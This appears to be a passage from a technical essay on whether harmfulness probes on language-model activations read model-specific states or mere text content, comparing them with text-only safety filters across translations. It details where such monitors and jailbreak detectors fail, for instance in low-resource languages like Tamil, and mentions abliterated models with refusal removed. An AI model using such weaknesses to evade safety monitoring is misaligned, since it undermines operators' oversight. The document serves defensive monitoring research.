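Suppose a probe that works in English also passes a translation test. Its original success in English might be explained in three ways. The probe may have relied on keywords, on content that any good encoder would recover from the text, or on a state specific to this model, such as the model's own judgement of the request, which could differ from that content.

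Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation after the test. We multiply its prior probability by the chance that the probe would survive if that explanation were true, then divide by the total for all three. The chances below are illustrative:

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of surviving translation | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.03 |
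| Content any good encoder recovers | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| State specific to this model | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.49 |

A probe that reads keywords has a small chance of passing the translation test, because names, numbers and loanwords sometimes survive translation. A probe that reads content recoverable from the text has a high chance, because encoders such as LaBSE preserve that content well in widely used languages. A probe that reads a model-specific state has the same high chance, because a model that judges requests by their content should often reach a similar judgement in another language.

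Passing the test is strong evidence against the keyword explanation, lowering its odds relative to recoverable content from 1:1 to 1:18. It doesn't help distinguish the other two explanations, because passing has a probability of 0.9 under both. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only by the ratio of its probabilities under each, which here is 1.

The same holds for different priors. If we began with 0.6 for keywords, 0.3 for recoverable content and 0.1 for a model-specific state, the posteriors would be about 0.08, 0.69 and 0.23. Recoverable content would still be three times as likely as a model-specific state, as it was before the test.

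Adding more languages does not help either. If we treat three languages as independent tests, the chance of passing all three is 0.05³, or about 0.0001, under the keyword explanation and 0.9³, or 0.73, under each of the other two explanations. Passing would therefore nearly rule out keywords without favoring either of the other two, and this remains true even with the 23 languages that Aziz and colleagues tested.

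Someone who favours the model-specific explanation could object that the priors should depend on what the probe predicts. This seems right. The recoverable-content explanation deserves a high prior when the probe predicts harmfulness, which depends largely on the text, and a lower one when it predicts whether the model will answer correctly, as in the experiment by Kyriakou and colleagues. But the translation test still doesn't change the odds between the two explanations.

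### What would separate the two explanations

A useful test needs an outcome that is more likely under one explanation than the other. An obvious candidate is to train a strong encoder-based classifier on the same English prompts and score it on the same translations. Suppose the chance that the encoder fails where the probe succeeds is 0.1 if the probe relies on content recoverable from the text, and 0.5 if it relies on a model-specific state. A failure would then favour the model-specific state by 5 to 1. A success would favour recoverable content by 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to 1, which is a modest shift because a model may well have an internal state that closely tracks the text's content.

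The figure of 0.1 is for an encoder that works well in the test language. LASER would probably have failed on Khmer prompts whatever the probe had detected, so we would have learned very little from its failure.

The probe's chances of surviving translation also change in a language that the probed model handles poorly. The model might recognise enough words to represent a prompt's general topic without understanding what the user wants. We might then give the probe a 0.05 chance of surviving if it reads keywords, 0.5 if it reads recoverable content and 0.2 if it reads a model-specific judgement. If it survived, the posteriors would be 0.07, 0.67 and 0.27, which favours recoverable content. If it failed, they would be 0.42, 0.22 and 0.36. Failure would make keywords plausible again, but the evidence would be weak, because a probe that reads the model's judgement would also be likely to fail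 when the model cannot understand the prompt. Asking the model to translate the prompts back into English would help to show whether it had understood them.

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) extracted concept directions from Hausa and Yoruba texts. Directions from native writing had a median cosine of only 0.34 with those from human translations and 0.40 with those from machine translations. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since each direction comes from a limited number of texts. Even so, a probe's failure on translated Yoruba may not predict how it would do on prompts written by Yoruba speakers.

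The choice of layer can affect the survival chances too, as OMNIGuard illustrates. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, wanted a classifier that would detect harmful prompts in any language, so they first searched Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for the layer where translations looked most alike. They measured this with a "universality score":

$$\text{U-Score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(e_i,l_i)-\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(e_i,l_j)$$

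Here *e*<sub>i</sub> is the model's vector for the *i*-th English sentence, averaged over its tokens, and *l*<sub>i</sub> is the vector for that sentence's translation. The first term is the average similarity between a sentence and its translation, and the second is the average similarity between sentences that are not translations of each other. Subtracting the second term corrects for layers where all sentences have similar vectors.

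The score was highest at layer 57 of 81. Verma and colleagues trained a small neural network on the activations from that layer, using harmful and harmless prompts in 37 of the 73 languages they studied. Its average accuracy was 86.22% on 53 natural languages and 73.06% on 20 "cipher languages", such as base64 and shifted alphabets, where translations were much less alike inside the model.

The U-Score is higher when translations are close together and other sentences are further apart, which is the same pattern LaBSE's loss favors. LaBSE's developers trained an encoder to produce this pattern, while Verma and colleagues left the language model's weights unchanged and looked for the layer where the pattern was already strongest. Choosing a layer cannot create alignment, so the result does show that Llama aligns many languages internally. But the probe's robustness to translation at layer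 57 is partly due to choosing that layer for its alignment, and a researcher who reports only that layer cannot claim that harmfulness has a language-neutral form throughout the model.

The choice of layer also makes the probe's robustness to translation poor evidence that it reads a model-specific state. Verma and colleagues chose layer 57 because it resembled a multilingual sentence encoder, without checking whether the model's refusals depend on that layer.

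## The case that meaning is model-internal only if the model uses it

Comparing a probe with a strong encoder tests how well two sets of numbers predict a label. On a stricter view, a meaning belongs to the model only if the model uses the information that the probe finds, and no such comparison can show that it does. The argument for this view starts from the limit noted earlier, that activations cannot contain information about a prompt that is not already in its text.

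### No more information than the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as a way of estimating mutual information, which is the amount that one thing tells us about another:

$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

Here *X* is the text and *Y* is the label. *H*(*Y*) is our uncertainty about the label before we see the text, measured in bits, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If *h*(*X*) stands for the activations that a model computes from the text, the limit is known as the data-processing inequality:

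$$I(Y;h(X))\le I(Y;X)$$

Take four equally likely prompts and a toy model whose activation is a single number:

| Prompt | Harmful? | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| How do I build a bomb? | Yes | 7 |
| How do I hide a bomb? | Yes | 4 |
| How do I defuse a bomb? | No | 4 |
| How do I build a shed? | No | 1 |

Before we see anything, the two labels are equally likely, so we have 1 bit of uncertainty. Reading the text removes all of it. An activation of 7 or 1 also determines the label, but an activation of 4 leaves both labels equally likely. Since an activation of 4 occurs half the time, the activations provide only 0.5 bits of information about the label. If the model gave the defusing question an activation of 3 instead of 4, the activations would provide the full bit, which is the maximum possible.

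Real activations are long vectors, so two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same ones. Pimentel and colleagues assume they never do. Under that assumption, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its activations, and the inequality becomes an equality. The same reasoning applies to translated prompts and to the vectors from an outside encoder such as LaBSE. If a probe reads activations from the model's reply, *X* has to include the reply.

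The inequality holds even when a model has learned something in training that the text does not state, such as whether the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true. This is because mutual information describes an ideal reader who already knows which label goes with every possible text. What the model has learned makes the label easier to work out, but the inequality does not measure how easy that is.

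The only advantage left to a probe is ease, but ease can make a large difference. Suppose we record two facts about a statement: *a* is 1 if it contains "not", and *b* is 1 if the rest of the statement is false. The whole statement is false when exactly one of them is 1. No linear classifier can compute this from *a* and *b*, because the scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same sum as the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the first two cannot both be higher than the last two. If a network also computes the product *ab*, the linear score *a* + *b* − 2*ab* is 1 when the statement is false and 0 when it is true. The product adds no information, since it can be calculated from *a* and *b*, but it makes an impossible task easy for a linear probe.

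Measured advantages can even be negative. Pimentel and colleagues compared vectors from a multilingual version of the language model BERT with fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context. Classifiers predicted a word's part of speech better from BERT's vectors in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. In theory BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about part of speech as fastText's, because the word itself can be recovered from them, but the classifiers and training data were not good enough to extract all of it.

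The result of a contest between a probe and an encoder thus depends on the encoder, the type of classifier and the number of examples. If a harmfulness probe beats every encoder available today but loses to a better one released next month, nothing inside the probed model has changed, so whether that model represents harmfulness can't have changed either. A loss is equally inconclusive, because the model might rely on a messy internal signal of harm while an outside encoder has a cleaner one.

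A simple probe's success still makes it more plausible that the model uses the information the probe extracts, but it doesn't show that the model does. The model's later layers also have to extract information from the activations, and Pimentel and colleagues accept that this success may show that the information is laid out conveniently for those layers.

### When a state represents something

Philosophers have long asked what makes an internal state about something, as opposed to merely correlated with it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three widely accepted criteria and turns each into an experiment on a language model:

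| Criterion | What it requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the property | A probe can predict the property |
| Use | The model uses that information to perform its task | Reducing the information makes the output worse |
| Misrepresentation | The state can be wrong about a particular input | Correcting the state improves the output |

Harding gives the example of a BERT model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. The model may have misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we would change the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the model now accepts the sentence. We could run a similar test of a safety probe on a model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process. If lowering only the harm signal leads the model to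 answer, the signal was misrepresenting the request.

A translation test addresses only the information criterion. It shows that the information is present in a form that one linear classifier can read in several languages. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for an internal state to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. This kind of robustness falls under coherence, which includes giving the same answer when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning.

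But they argue that coherence is too weak on its own, because many properties other than truth are equally coherent. A probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" would also survive rephrasing, and would agree with a truth probe on most of the uncontroversial statements that researchers can label. Translation would not separate the two either, since it leaves both properties unchanged. Accuracy has the same weakness. Truth probes that failed on negated statements had scored over 80% on a set of common facts that contained no negations.

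*Representation in large language models* (2025) has nearly the same information condition as Harding and a closely related use condition, but rejects Harding's third criterion, misrepresentation, as a separate requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein also consider it redundant, since any state that represents truth could assign the wrong truth value. The 2025 paper also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. This matters for harmfulness, because a model might use a harm signal when asked to moderate a forum but ignore it when deciding whether to answer a request.

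Error is useful evidence, whatever its place in the definition. When an internal state is wrong and the model's behaviour goes wrong with it, we can tell the state apart from an outside reader's verdict, which we can't do while the state matches what the text means. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a small example in which part of a network treats two different inputs as the same, and this error helps explain why the network outputs the wrong label.

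Whether it matters that the model uses the information a probe detects depends on the probe's purpose. An accurate classifier is enough for a company that wants to catch dangerous requests, even if the model ignores what the classifier detects. Someone who wants to know whether a model believes its own answer also needs evidence that the model uses that information, because the question is about the model.

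### Changing the state and watching the output

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a state is to change that state. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues did this for grammar in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, and their experiments show how easily evidence about a probe can be mistaken for evidence about the model.

They studied Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B in 23 languages. For each language and each grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a linear probe on activations from the middle layer. They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few "features" that are easier to interpret. They then identified the 32 features that most influenced each probe. For the same concept in different languages, these sets overlapped by up to half. One feature was among the most influential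 in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

Removing every feature that two or more languages shared lowered the probes' performance in Llama to 61% on average, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it almost as much, to 64%. This is good evidence that the probes in different languages rely on the same features, but it is not evidence that Llama relies on them, because the experiment measured only the probes' answers, not Llama's.

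A second experiment measured the model's own output. Brinkmann and colleagues asked Llama to translate sentences among English, French, German and Turkish, and set a single feature well above its usual range while the model wrote. They then ran the altered and unaltered translations back through the normal model and used the probes to check whether the intended property had changed, for example from present to past tense. Changing one feature was often enough to change the property, though for some concepts it often failed. Other grammatical properties seldom changed. This selectivity matters because an intervention that disrupted everything would also change the tense.

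This comes much closer to showing use. Turning a feature up shows that it can affect the output, which is slightly weaker than showing that the model normally depends on it. To show dependence, one would have to remove the feature and find that the model's translations get worse. For harmfulness, Aziz and colleagues both added and removed their direction, and refusals changed both times.

In its discussion of limitations, the paper reports an informal observation that some features that strongly affected a probe had no similar effect on what the model wrote. This view predicts such a gap. A probe could therefore work in all 23 languages by reading features that make little difference to the model's output.

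### Two accurate directions, 73 degrees apart

Llorente-Saguer's two harm directions show the same gap. One was extracted from the largest values across a prompt's tokens and the other from the final token. On four small instruction-tuned models, their average AUROCs were 0.990 and 0.991. Each also worked on activations extracted the other way, with average AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.940. Yet the two directions are 73 degrees apart, so only about 9% of either one's squared length lies along the other.

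To see how separate they were, Llorente-Saguer removed the final-token direction *v* from every activation *h*:

$$h' = h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

This subtracts the part of *h* that lies along the unit vector *v*. A new probe, trained from scratch on the resulting final-token activations, performed much worse. In Llama-3.2-1B, its AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.601. When the probe used the largest values across the tokens instead, removing the same direction changed the AUROC by no more than 0.02.

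A simple example shows why a probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. Suppose an activation has two numbers, both of which average 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, with the same spread. A probe that reads only the first number and a probe that reads only the second are equally accurate, though their directions are at right angles. If the model refuses whenever the first number exceeds 0.5, setting that number to zero will end its refusals, while setting the second to zero will not affect them. Measuring the probes' accuracy cannot reveal which number the model uses, however many languages we test.

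Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the two real directions reflect one feature or two, and the study did not test other languages. It included "abliterated" models, whose weights have been edited to remove the ability to refuse. Harm probes on these models had AUROCs within 0.003 of those on the unedited versions, so the probe's accuracy didn't indicate whether the model would refuse. An abliterated model may still use information about harm in other ways, such as in adding a warning, so the result doesn't show that the information is unused.

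### One text, two models

We can also connect a probe with its model without interventions, by comparing probes on two language models that misunderstand different prompts. A text-only classifier gives a text the same score whichever model we are studying. If the probes' scores differ between the models, and the differences follow each model's own mistakes, the probes are doing something that a text-only classifier cannot.

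Nobody seems to have run this test on harmfulness in translation, but the design is simple. It needs two models, A and B, and one language that both understand imperfectly, such as Swahili:

1. Train a harmfulness probe on each model's activations, using the same English prompts and labels.
2. Collect harmful Swahili prompts and harmless lookalikes, written by Swahili speakers.
3. Ask each model to explain in English what each Swahili prompt requests. People who cannot see the probe scores then judge whether the explanation describes a harmful request.
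4. Keep the prompts that one model took to be harmful and the other took to be harmless.
5. Rank all the Swahili prompts by each probe's score, and check whether the model that took a prompt to be harmful also ranks it higher.

For instance, model A might explain a Swahili question about defusing a bomb as one about building a bomb, while model B explains it correctly. If the probes follow the models' readings, the prompt should rank high on A's probe and low on B's. The text-only classifier would give the prompt the same score, say 0.3, for both models.

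The text-only classifier has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 here, however good it is. Each remaining prompt appears twice, once as a positive for the model that took it to be harmful and once as a negative for the other model. The classifier gives it the same score both times, so the positives and negatives have identical sets of scores.

Suppose that 40 prompts remain, 20 that only A reads as harmful and 20 that only B does. If the probes rank the right model higher for 32 of them, guessing would do at least as well only about once in 11,000 attempts. Because the prompts are evenly split, the probes would be right only 20 times if every prompt simply ranked higher in A.

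The data-processing inequality limits this test too, because a model's reading is itself computed from the text. A researcher could train a separate text-only classifier to predict each model's readings, and the two classifiers could then give the same prompt different scores. The test would show that probes trained only on correct English labels pick up mistakes that those labels don't contain. It wouldn't show that a probe tracks whole sentences. If A can't interpret the Swahili word for "defuse", its activations may represent "bomb" and little else, and a probe that responds only to that concept would match A's mistake perfectly. Showing that the probed state caused the mistake would still require an intervention.

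The closest existing experiment, in *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), concerns correct answers rather than harm. It tested whether a model's activations predict its own success on a question better than another model's activations do. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B as an outside encoder. All the probes learned to predict the same target model's correctness. This is the harder version of the test, because the probes on other models' activations also train on the target model's mistakes.

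Across all the questions, a model's own activations had little or no advantage over another model's in predicting whether it would answer correctly. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a probe could predict one model's success from signs that another would succeed. Ashuach and colleagues also tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the target model's own activations gave better predictions for all three models, by about 5%, but on mathematical questions they still had no advantage.

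The paper calls the factual advantage "privileged knowledge" and suggests that it comes from each model retrieving its own memories. "Privileged" can only mean that the information was hard for these classifiers to extract from the question by other means. Still, we would expect this effect if activations contain an easily read record of something specific to one model. The researchers saw the effect only when they looked at cases where the models disagreed. Testing a harmfulness probe in a language that every model understands well would produce few such cases.

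### Interventions can mislead too

Defenders of baseline contests can reply that interventions are not conclusive. To change one property of an activation without disturbing the others, a researcher needs to know what else the activation encodes. Harding's version of the test requires that probes for every other property give nearly the same outputs as before, but in practice researchers can check only a few properties. If an activation encodes violence and illegality along overlapping directions, removing "harm" may remove some of both, and researchers could not tell from a drop in refusals which removal caused it.

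A null result is also ambiguous. The model may have backup mechanisms that restore the output, as Harding notes, or it may encode the same information in a form that a linear edit leaves intact. One popular method removes a property by repeatedly training linear probes and deleting the directions they use, but non-linear probes can still recover the property.

Interventions can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many intervention methods push activations away from the values a network normally produces. This is sometimes harmless, but the paper constructs examples in which the unusual values activate a pathway that ordinary inputs do not, and the output still changes as the researcher predicted.

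*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) looked for this problem in real models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units behaving abnormally. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one method applied at the final token on a subject-verb agreement task. The paper calls these only candidates for a wrong mechanism. They are still a warning for safety research, because Aziz and colleagues and Balani and Panda both used the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. The features in the grammar experiment also needed values well outside their normal range.

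A text-only baseline avoids these problems because it doesn't use the model, and it can expose explanations that an intervention might miss. The harmful prompts in Llorente-Saguer's training data came from AdvBench, where every prompt ends in a full stop, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, where almost none has closing punctuation. Before Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation, a classifier that checked only for it had an AUROC above 0.99. A probe trained on the original prompts could have learned to detect full stops, which machine translation usually preserves. A researcher who went straight to interventions might have spent weeks studying such a probe as a representation of harm, a mistake that a one-line text classifier would have revealed.

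## Whether text-only safety classifiers survive translation in practice

The case for text-only classifiers has so far relied on how multilingual encoders behave in general. Results from complete safety filters are more direct evidence. Some filters that see only the text work almost as well after translation, while others nearly stop working.

### A list of English attacks

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested a filter with no trained classifier at all. They collected 13,811 unsafe English prompts, mostly jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules), and computed a vector for each one with BGE-M3, an open multilingual encoder. The filter scores a new prompt by its similarity to the closest entry on the list:

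$$s(x)=\max_{c}\; x\cdot c$$

Here *x* is the prompt's vector, *c* runs over the list, and all vectors have length 1. A prompt and its translation get similar scores if the encoder maps them to nearby vectors, by the same inequality as for a linear classifier.

The researchers translated four English test sets into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, using both Google Translate and an open model. The Chinese results with Google Translate are fairly typical:

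| Test set | AUROC, English | AUROC, Chinese | Retention | TPR at 1% FPR, English | TPR at 1% FPR, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt-injection-safety | 0.830 | 0.792 | 88% | 25.6% | 22.8% |
| safe-guard-prompt-injection | 0.993 | 0.991 | over 99% | 91.9% | 87.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.719 | 0.702 | 92% | 23.0% | 21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.620 | 0.619 | about 99% | 3.3% | 5.3% |

These AUROCs come from the paper's detailed tables. Its summary table instead gives 0.884 for Chinese on the second test set and 0.618 for English on JailbreakBench. Those figures would change the two retentions to 78% and 172%, but the 0.884 cannot be right. At one threshold, the filter caught 94.7% of the unsafe Chinese prompts with 3.6% false alarms. Lowering the threshold cannot reduce the share it catches, so the AUROC must be at least 0.947 × 0.964, or 0.913. The summary table probably mixes two measures,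 because the figures that differ are within 0.002 of the average of the filter's accuracy on unsafe and on safe prompts at a single threshold.

On the second test set, the filter is strong in both English and Chinese, even though it has no access to any chatbot's activations. The reply to the translation argument predicts this result. On Aegis 2.0, retention is just as high, but the filter catches only about one in thirty unsafe prompts in English. That test set covers many kinds of harm that look nothing like the jailbreaks on the list. Retention is high there because the filter detects so little in English to begin with, and a weak probe could pass a translation test in the same way.

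Retention is also imprecise when a detector is weak. JailbreakBench has 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, so an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, about a sixth of the filter's margin over chance in English. A few unusual prompts could therefore move the filter's retention well above or below 100%.

The choice of encoder matters too. With multilingual-e5-large in place of BGE-M3, the AUROC on Aegis 2.0 fell from 0.635 in English to 0.510 in Chinese, which is close to guessing. On the first test set, the BGE-M3 threshold that kept false alarms between 1% and 2% was 0.79 in English but 0.73 to 0.75 in the other languages. Aziz and colleagues found the same kind of drop in the scores of their activation probe, so this problem is not specific to text-only filters.

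### A classifier trained on Singlish

LionGuard 2 (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) is a closer match to the usual translation test, because its developers trained it on essentially one language and then tested it on translations. The Singapore government uses it to filter chatbot inputs and outputs. A frozen OpenAI encoder, text-embedding-3-large, turns each text into 3,072 numbers, and a small neural network with 0.85 million parameters classifies them.

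Most of the 26,207 training texts are comments from Singaporean forums, many of them in Singlish, an English-based creole that borrows from Malay, Tamil and Hokkien. The rest are mainly in English. Chinese, Malay and Tamil appear only where Singlish speakers mix them in.

*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the main test set, RabakBench. Three language models labelled 1,341 Singlish texts by majority vote. GPT-4o mini then translated the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, using example translations that language professionals had selected or written. Each translation kept the label of its original. The same three models also labelled LionGuard 2's training data, which may give LionGuard 2 an advantage over rival filters but shouldn't favour one language over another.

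Both papers report F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, with recall *R*, the share of unsafe texts that the filter flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 depends on how common unsafe texts are. In RabakBench they make up 76.6%, so a filter that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.766, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.87. The table gives F1 scores multiplied by 100:

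| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 87 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |

(One table in the LionGuard 2 paper swaps the Malay and Chinese labels. The scores that Chua and colleagues give for the same rival filters show that 87.8 belongs to Chinese.)

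A high F1 is hard to interpret because flagging everything, as in the first row, scores 0.87, the same as a far more useful filter with 95% precision and 80% recall. Low scores are more informative. If LionGuard 2's precision in Tamil was at least 0.766, the precision of random flagging, then its F1 implies that it caught between 50% and 59% of the unsafe Tamil texts. In Singlish it must have caught at least 79%. An AUROC for each language would have shown how much of this gap comes from a threshold that suits Singlish but not Tamil.

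Native speakers also wrote 391 test cases by hand, some deliberately tricky, which avoids the worry that a classifier is responding to quirks of machine translation. Tan and colleagues scored these cases with a version of F1 that averages over safe and unsafe cases, weighted by how common each is. LionGuard 2 scored 85.0 in Chinese, 81.4 in Malay and 41.1 in Tamil. Flagging everything would have scored about 76, 76 and 53, so LionGuard 2 beat that baseline in Chinese and Malay but fell below it in Tamil.

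Tan and colleagues also trained the same small network on vectors from other encoders. Snowflake's arctic-embed aligned English sentences with their Tamil translations more closely than BGE-M3 did (average cosine 0.739 against 0.641), but the classifier built on it scored lower on Tamil RabakBench (41.7 against 51.0). OpenAI's encoder aligned Tamil less closely than BGE-M3 did, yet its classifier scored 66.6. As the earlier inequality suggests, overall similarity between translations is a poor guide to how well a particular classifier will transfer, so a researcher who picks a baseline encoder by average cosine could easily pick a weak one.

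A version of the classifier trained only on Singlish scored 50.9 on Tamil RabakBench, but adding Malay and Tamil translations of the Singlish texts to the training data lowered the score to 23.1. Tan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o mini, which translated the texts without the carefully chosen examples, lost some of the toxicity or misunderstood the context.

### Guard models

Guard models are language models fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. They are also text-only baselines, though much larger than LionGuard 2's classifier.

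WildGuard's results show that a text-only classifier can fail on translated text, and that size alone doesn't prevent this. The model has seven billion parameters and was trained on English data. On RabakBench, its F1 fell from 78.9 in Singlish to 2.3 in Tamil, which means it caught only about 1% of the unsafe Tamil texts. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports a similar drop on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts, from 93.9 in English to 17.3 in Arabic.

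One remedy is to train on many languages. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, including 1.47 million machine translations. On prompts from the Aegis dataset, the version built on Qwen2.5-7B had an F1 of 87.9 in English and 83.0 in translation. MD Judge, an older guard model, had an F1 of 83.0 in English but only 42.5 in translation.

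PolyGuard did much worse on another test, XSafety, where its F1 fell from 72.1 in English to 35.3 in other languages. All eleven filters that Kumar and colleagues tested on XSafety scored lower outside English, and most lost at least half their score. GPT-4o supplied the test's safety labels. Because filters with such different training all scored lower, the labels or the mix of prompts may have changed along with the language.

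*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes the filter with the most even scores on RabakBench. The team trained it on 1.19 million examples, about 27% of them in Chinese and 22% in English, and used machine translation to cover 15 more languages. The training data paired unsafe prompts with harmless ones of similar form, such as a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake.

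Qwen3Guard scores 83.3 on Tamil, even though Tamil is not among the 13 languages that make up over 94% of its training data. The guard probably relies heavily on what the underlying Qwen3 model had already learned about Tamil. To that extent, it resembles a probe that is trained to detect harm in some languages and depends on a language model to connect those languages to others.

Qwen3Guard has internal representations of its own, but it still counts as an outside reader of the text because those representations don't belong to the model being probed. They therefore don't make the comparison unfair, though someone who thinks that probes read model-internal meaning might object that they do.

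PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard are weaker evidence than LionGuard 2 that a classifier trained only in English would transfer to other languages. Their developers trained them on several languages, so their scores don't measure that kind of transfer. The scores still show that text-only classifiers can work well in many languages. To compare a probe with these classifiers fairly, a researcher would have to train the probe on the same multilingual data, or train both the probe and the classifier only on English.

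### Translating the prompt first

An English-only classifier can handle other languages if a machine first translates every prompt into English. In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on toxic comments in 17 languages. People had written and labelled the comments in each language, so the test did not depend on translations of English originals.

The researchers compared the best translate-first system in each language with the best classifier that read the original text. Translating first gave a higher AUROC in 13 of the 16 languages that had a direct classifier trained on data from a different source than the test data. In Ukrainian, for example, it reached 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the direct classifier. In the seven languages that had a direct classifier trained on the same kind of data as the test, translating first scored higher in three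 and tied in two after rounding.

Four of the 13 wins mean little because both approaches had AUROCs below 0.5 in those languages (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu), so they ranked toxic comments below harmless ones more often than not. Both also scored below 0.5 in Hindi and Hebrew, where translating first did not win. In the other ten languages, both approaches beat chance, and translating first won in all but Arabic.

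The comparison somewhat favours translation, because Bell and colleagues chose the best system for each language after seeing the test scores and had more translate-first combinations to choose from. When they used a single multilingual classifier for both approaches, translating first still did better in 12 of 16 languages. Translation helped most in languages with plenty of text on the web and good translation systems, so the AUROC of 0.99 after translation from Amharic, which has very little text on the web, is surprising.

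Safety training can also interfere with translation. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes refused to translate toxic comments, so the classifier had no translation to classify. Fine-tuning the model on translation greatly reduced these refusals.

The typical probe test should be easier for a translate-first system than these comments were. The researcher translates English prompts into, say, Spanish, and the system translates them back. In the earlier example, "¿Cómo construyo una bomba?" becomes "How do I build a bomb?" again, and the word-count classifier gives it the same score. A classifier that only counts English words could therefore pass a Spanish translation test if it is paired with a good translator.

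A probe might pass a translation test in much the same way if the language model does the translating and the probe responds to single alarming words, as the high-stakes probe did to "emergency".

### When only accuracy and cost matter

This dispute may not matter to people who build monitors. They need to know how many attacks a monitor catches in each language their users speak, how many false alarms it raises, and what it costs to run. If a probe and a text-only classifier do equally well on these measures, it makes no practical difference whose meaning either one reads.

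A text-only classifier can be trained quickly on little compute. In an early LionGuard 2 experiment, a small network took 60 seconds to train on an ordinary processor, whereas fine-tuning the guard model LlamaGuard 3 8B took 16 hours on a data-centre chip. The two had similar F1 scores on the developers' own test set (82.9 for the small network and 82.1 for LlamaGuard), but LlamaGuard did better on the Singlish part of RabakBench, with 89.8 against 85.8.

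When LionGuard 2 runs, its encoder handles about 250 tokens per second and its classifier about 15,000, so the encoder accounts for nearly all of the delay. A probe needs no separate encoder. On a model like Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe that reads the last token needs only 3,584 multiplications per prompt, while the model needs billions for every token.

In their work on Gemini, Kramár and colleagues found that combining probes with a language model prompted as a classifier could give high accuracy at low cost. Suppose checking a request with the prompted model costs as much as answering it. If a probe sends that model only the most suspicious 2% of requests, checking adds about 2% to the bill instead of doubling it.

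The second model can clear many of the probe's false alarms, but it never receives the attacks that the probe misses. If the probe catches 95% of attacks and the second model confirms 90% of those, the pair catches 85.5%. If the probe catches only 40% of attacks in Amharic, the pair can't catch more than 40%. A company that uses this arrangement should therefore test the probe separately in each language.

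Text-only classifiers can also protect a chatbot whose activations the operator can't access, and they keep working when the chatbot changes, whereas a probe generally needs retraining for a new model. However, LionGuard 2 would need retesting, and perhaps retraining, if OpenAI changed its encoder.

The monitor builder's view is reasonable for deciding what to deploy, but it doesn't settle either of the stronger claims about probes. A company might sensibly choose a probe over a slightly more accurate outside encoder because the probe takes almost no compute to run. That choice wouldn't be evidence that activations make harmfulness easier to read than the encoder's vectors do, or that the chatbot uses what the probe detects.

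## Which cues other than words survive translation

Translating a request changes nearly all its words, but a command usually stays a command, a long request usually stays longer than a short one, and a question about explosives is still about explosives. If the harmful and harmless prompts in a dataset differ in one of these ways, a probe can learn that difference from the English prompts and use it to classify the Swahili translations.

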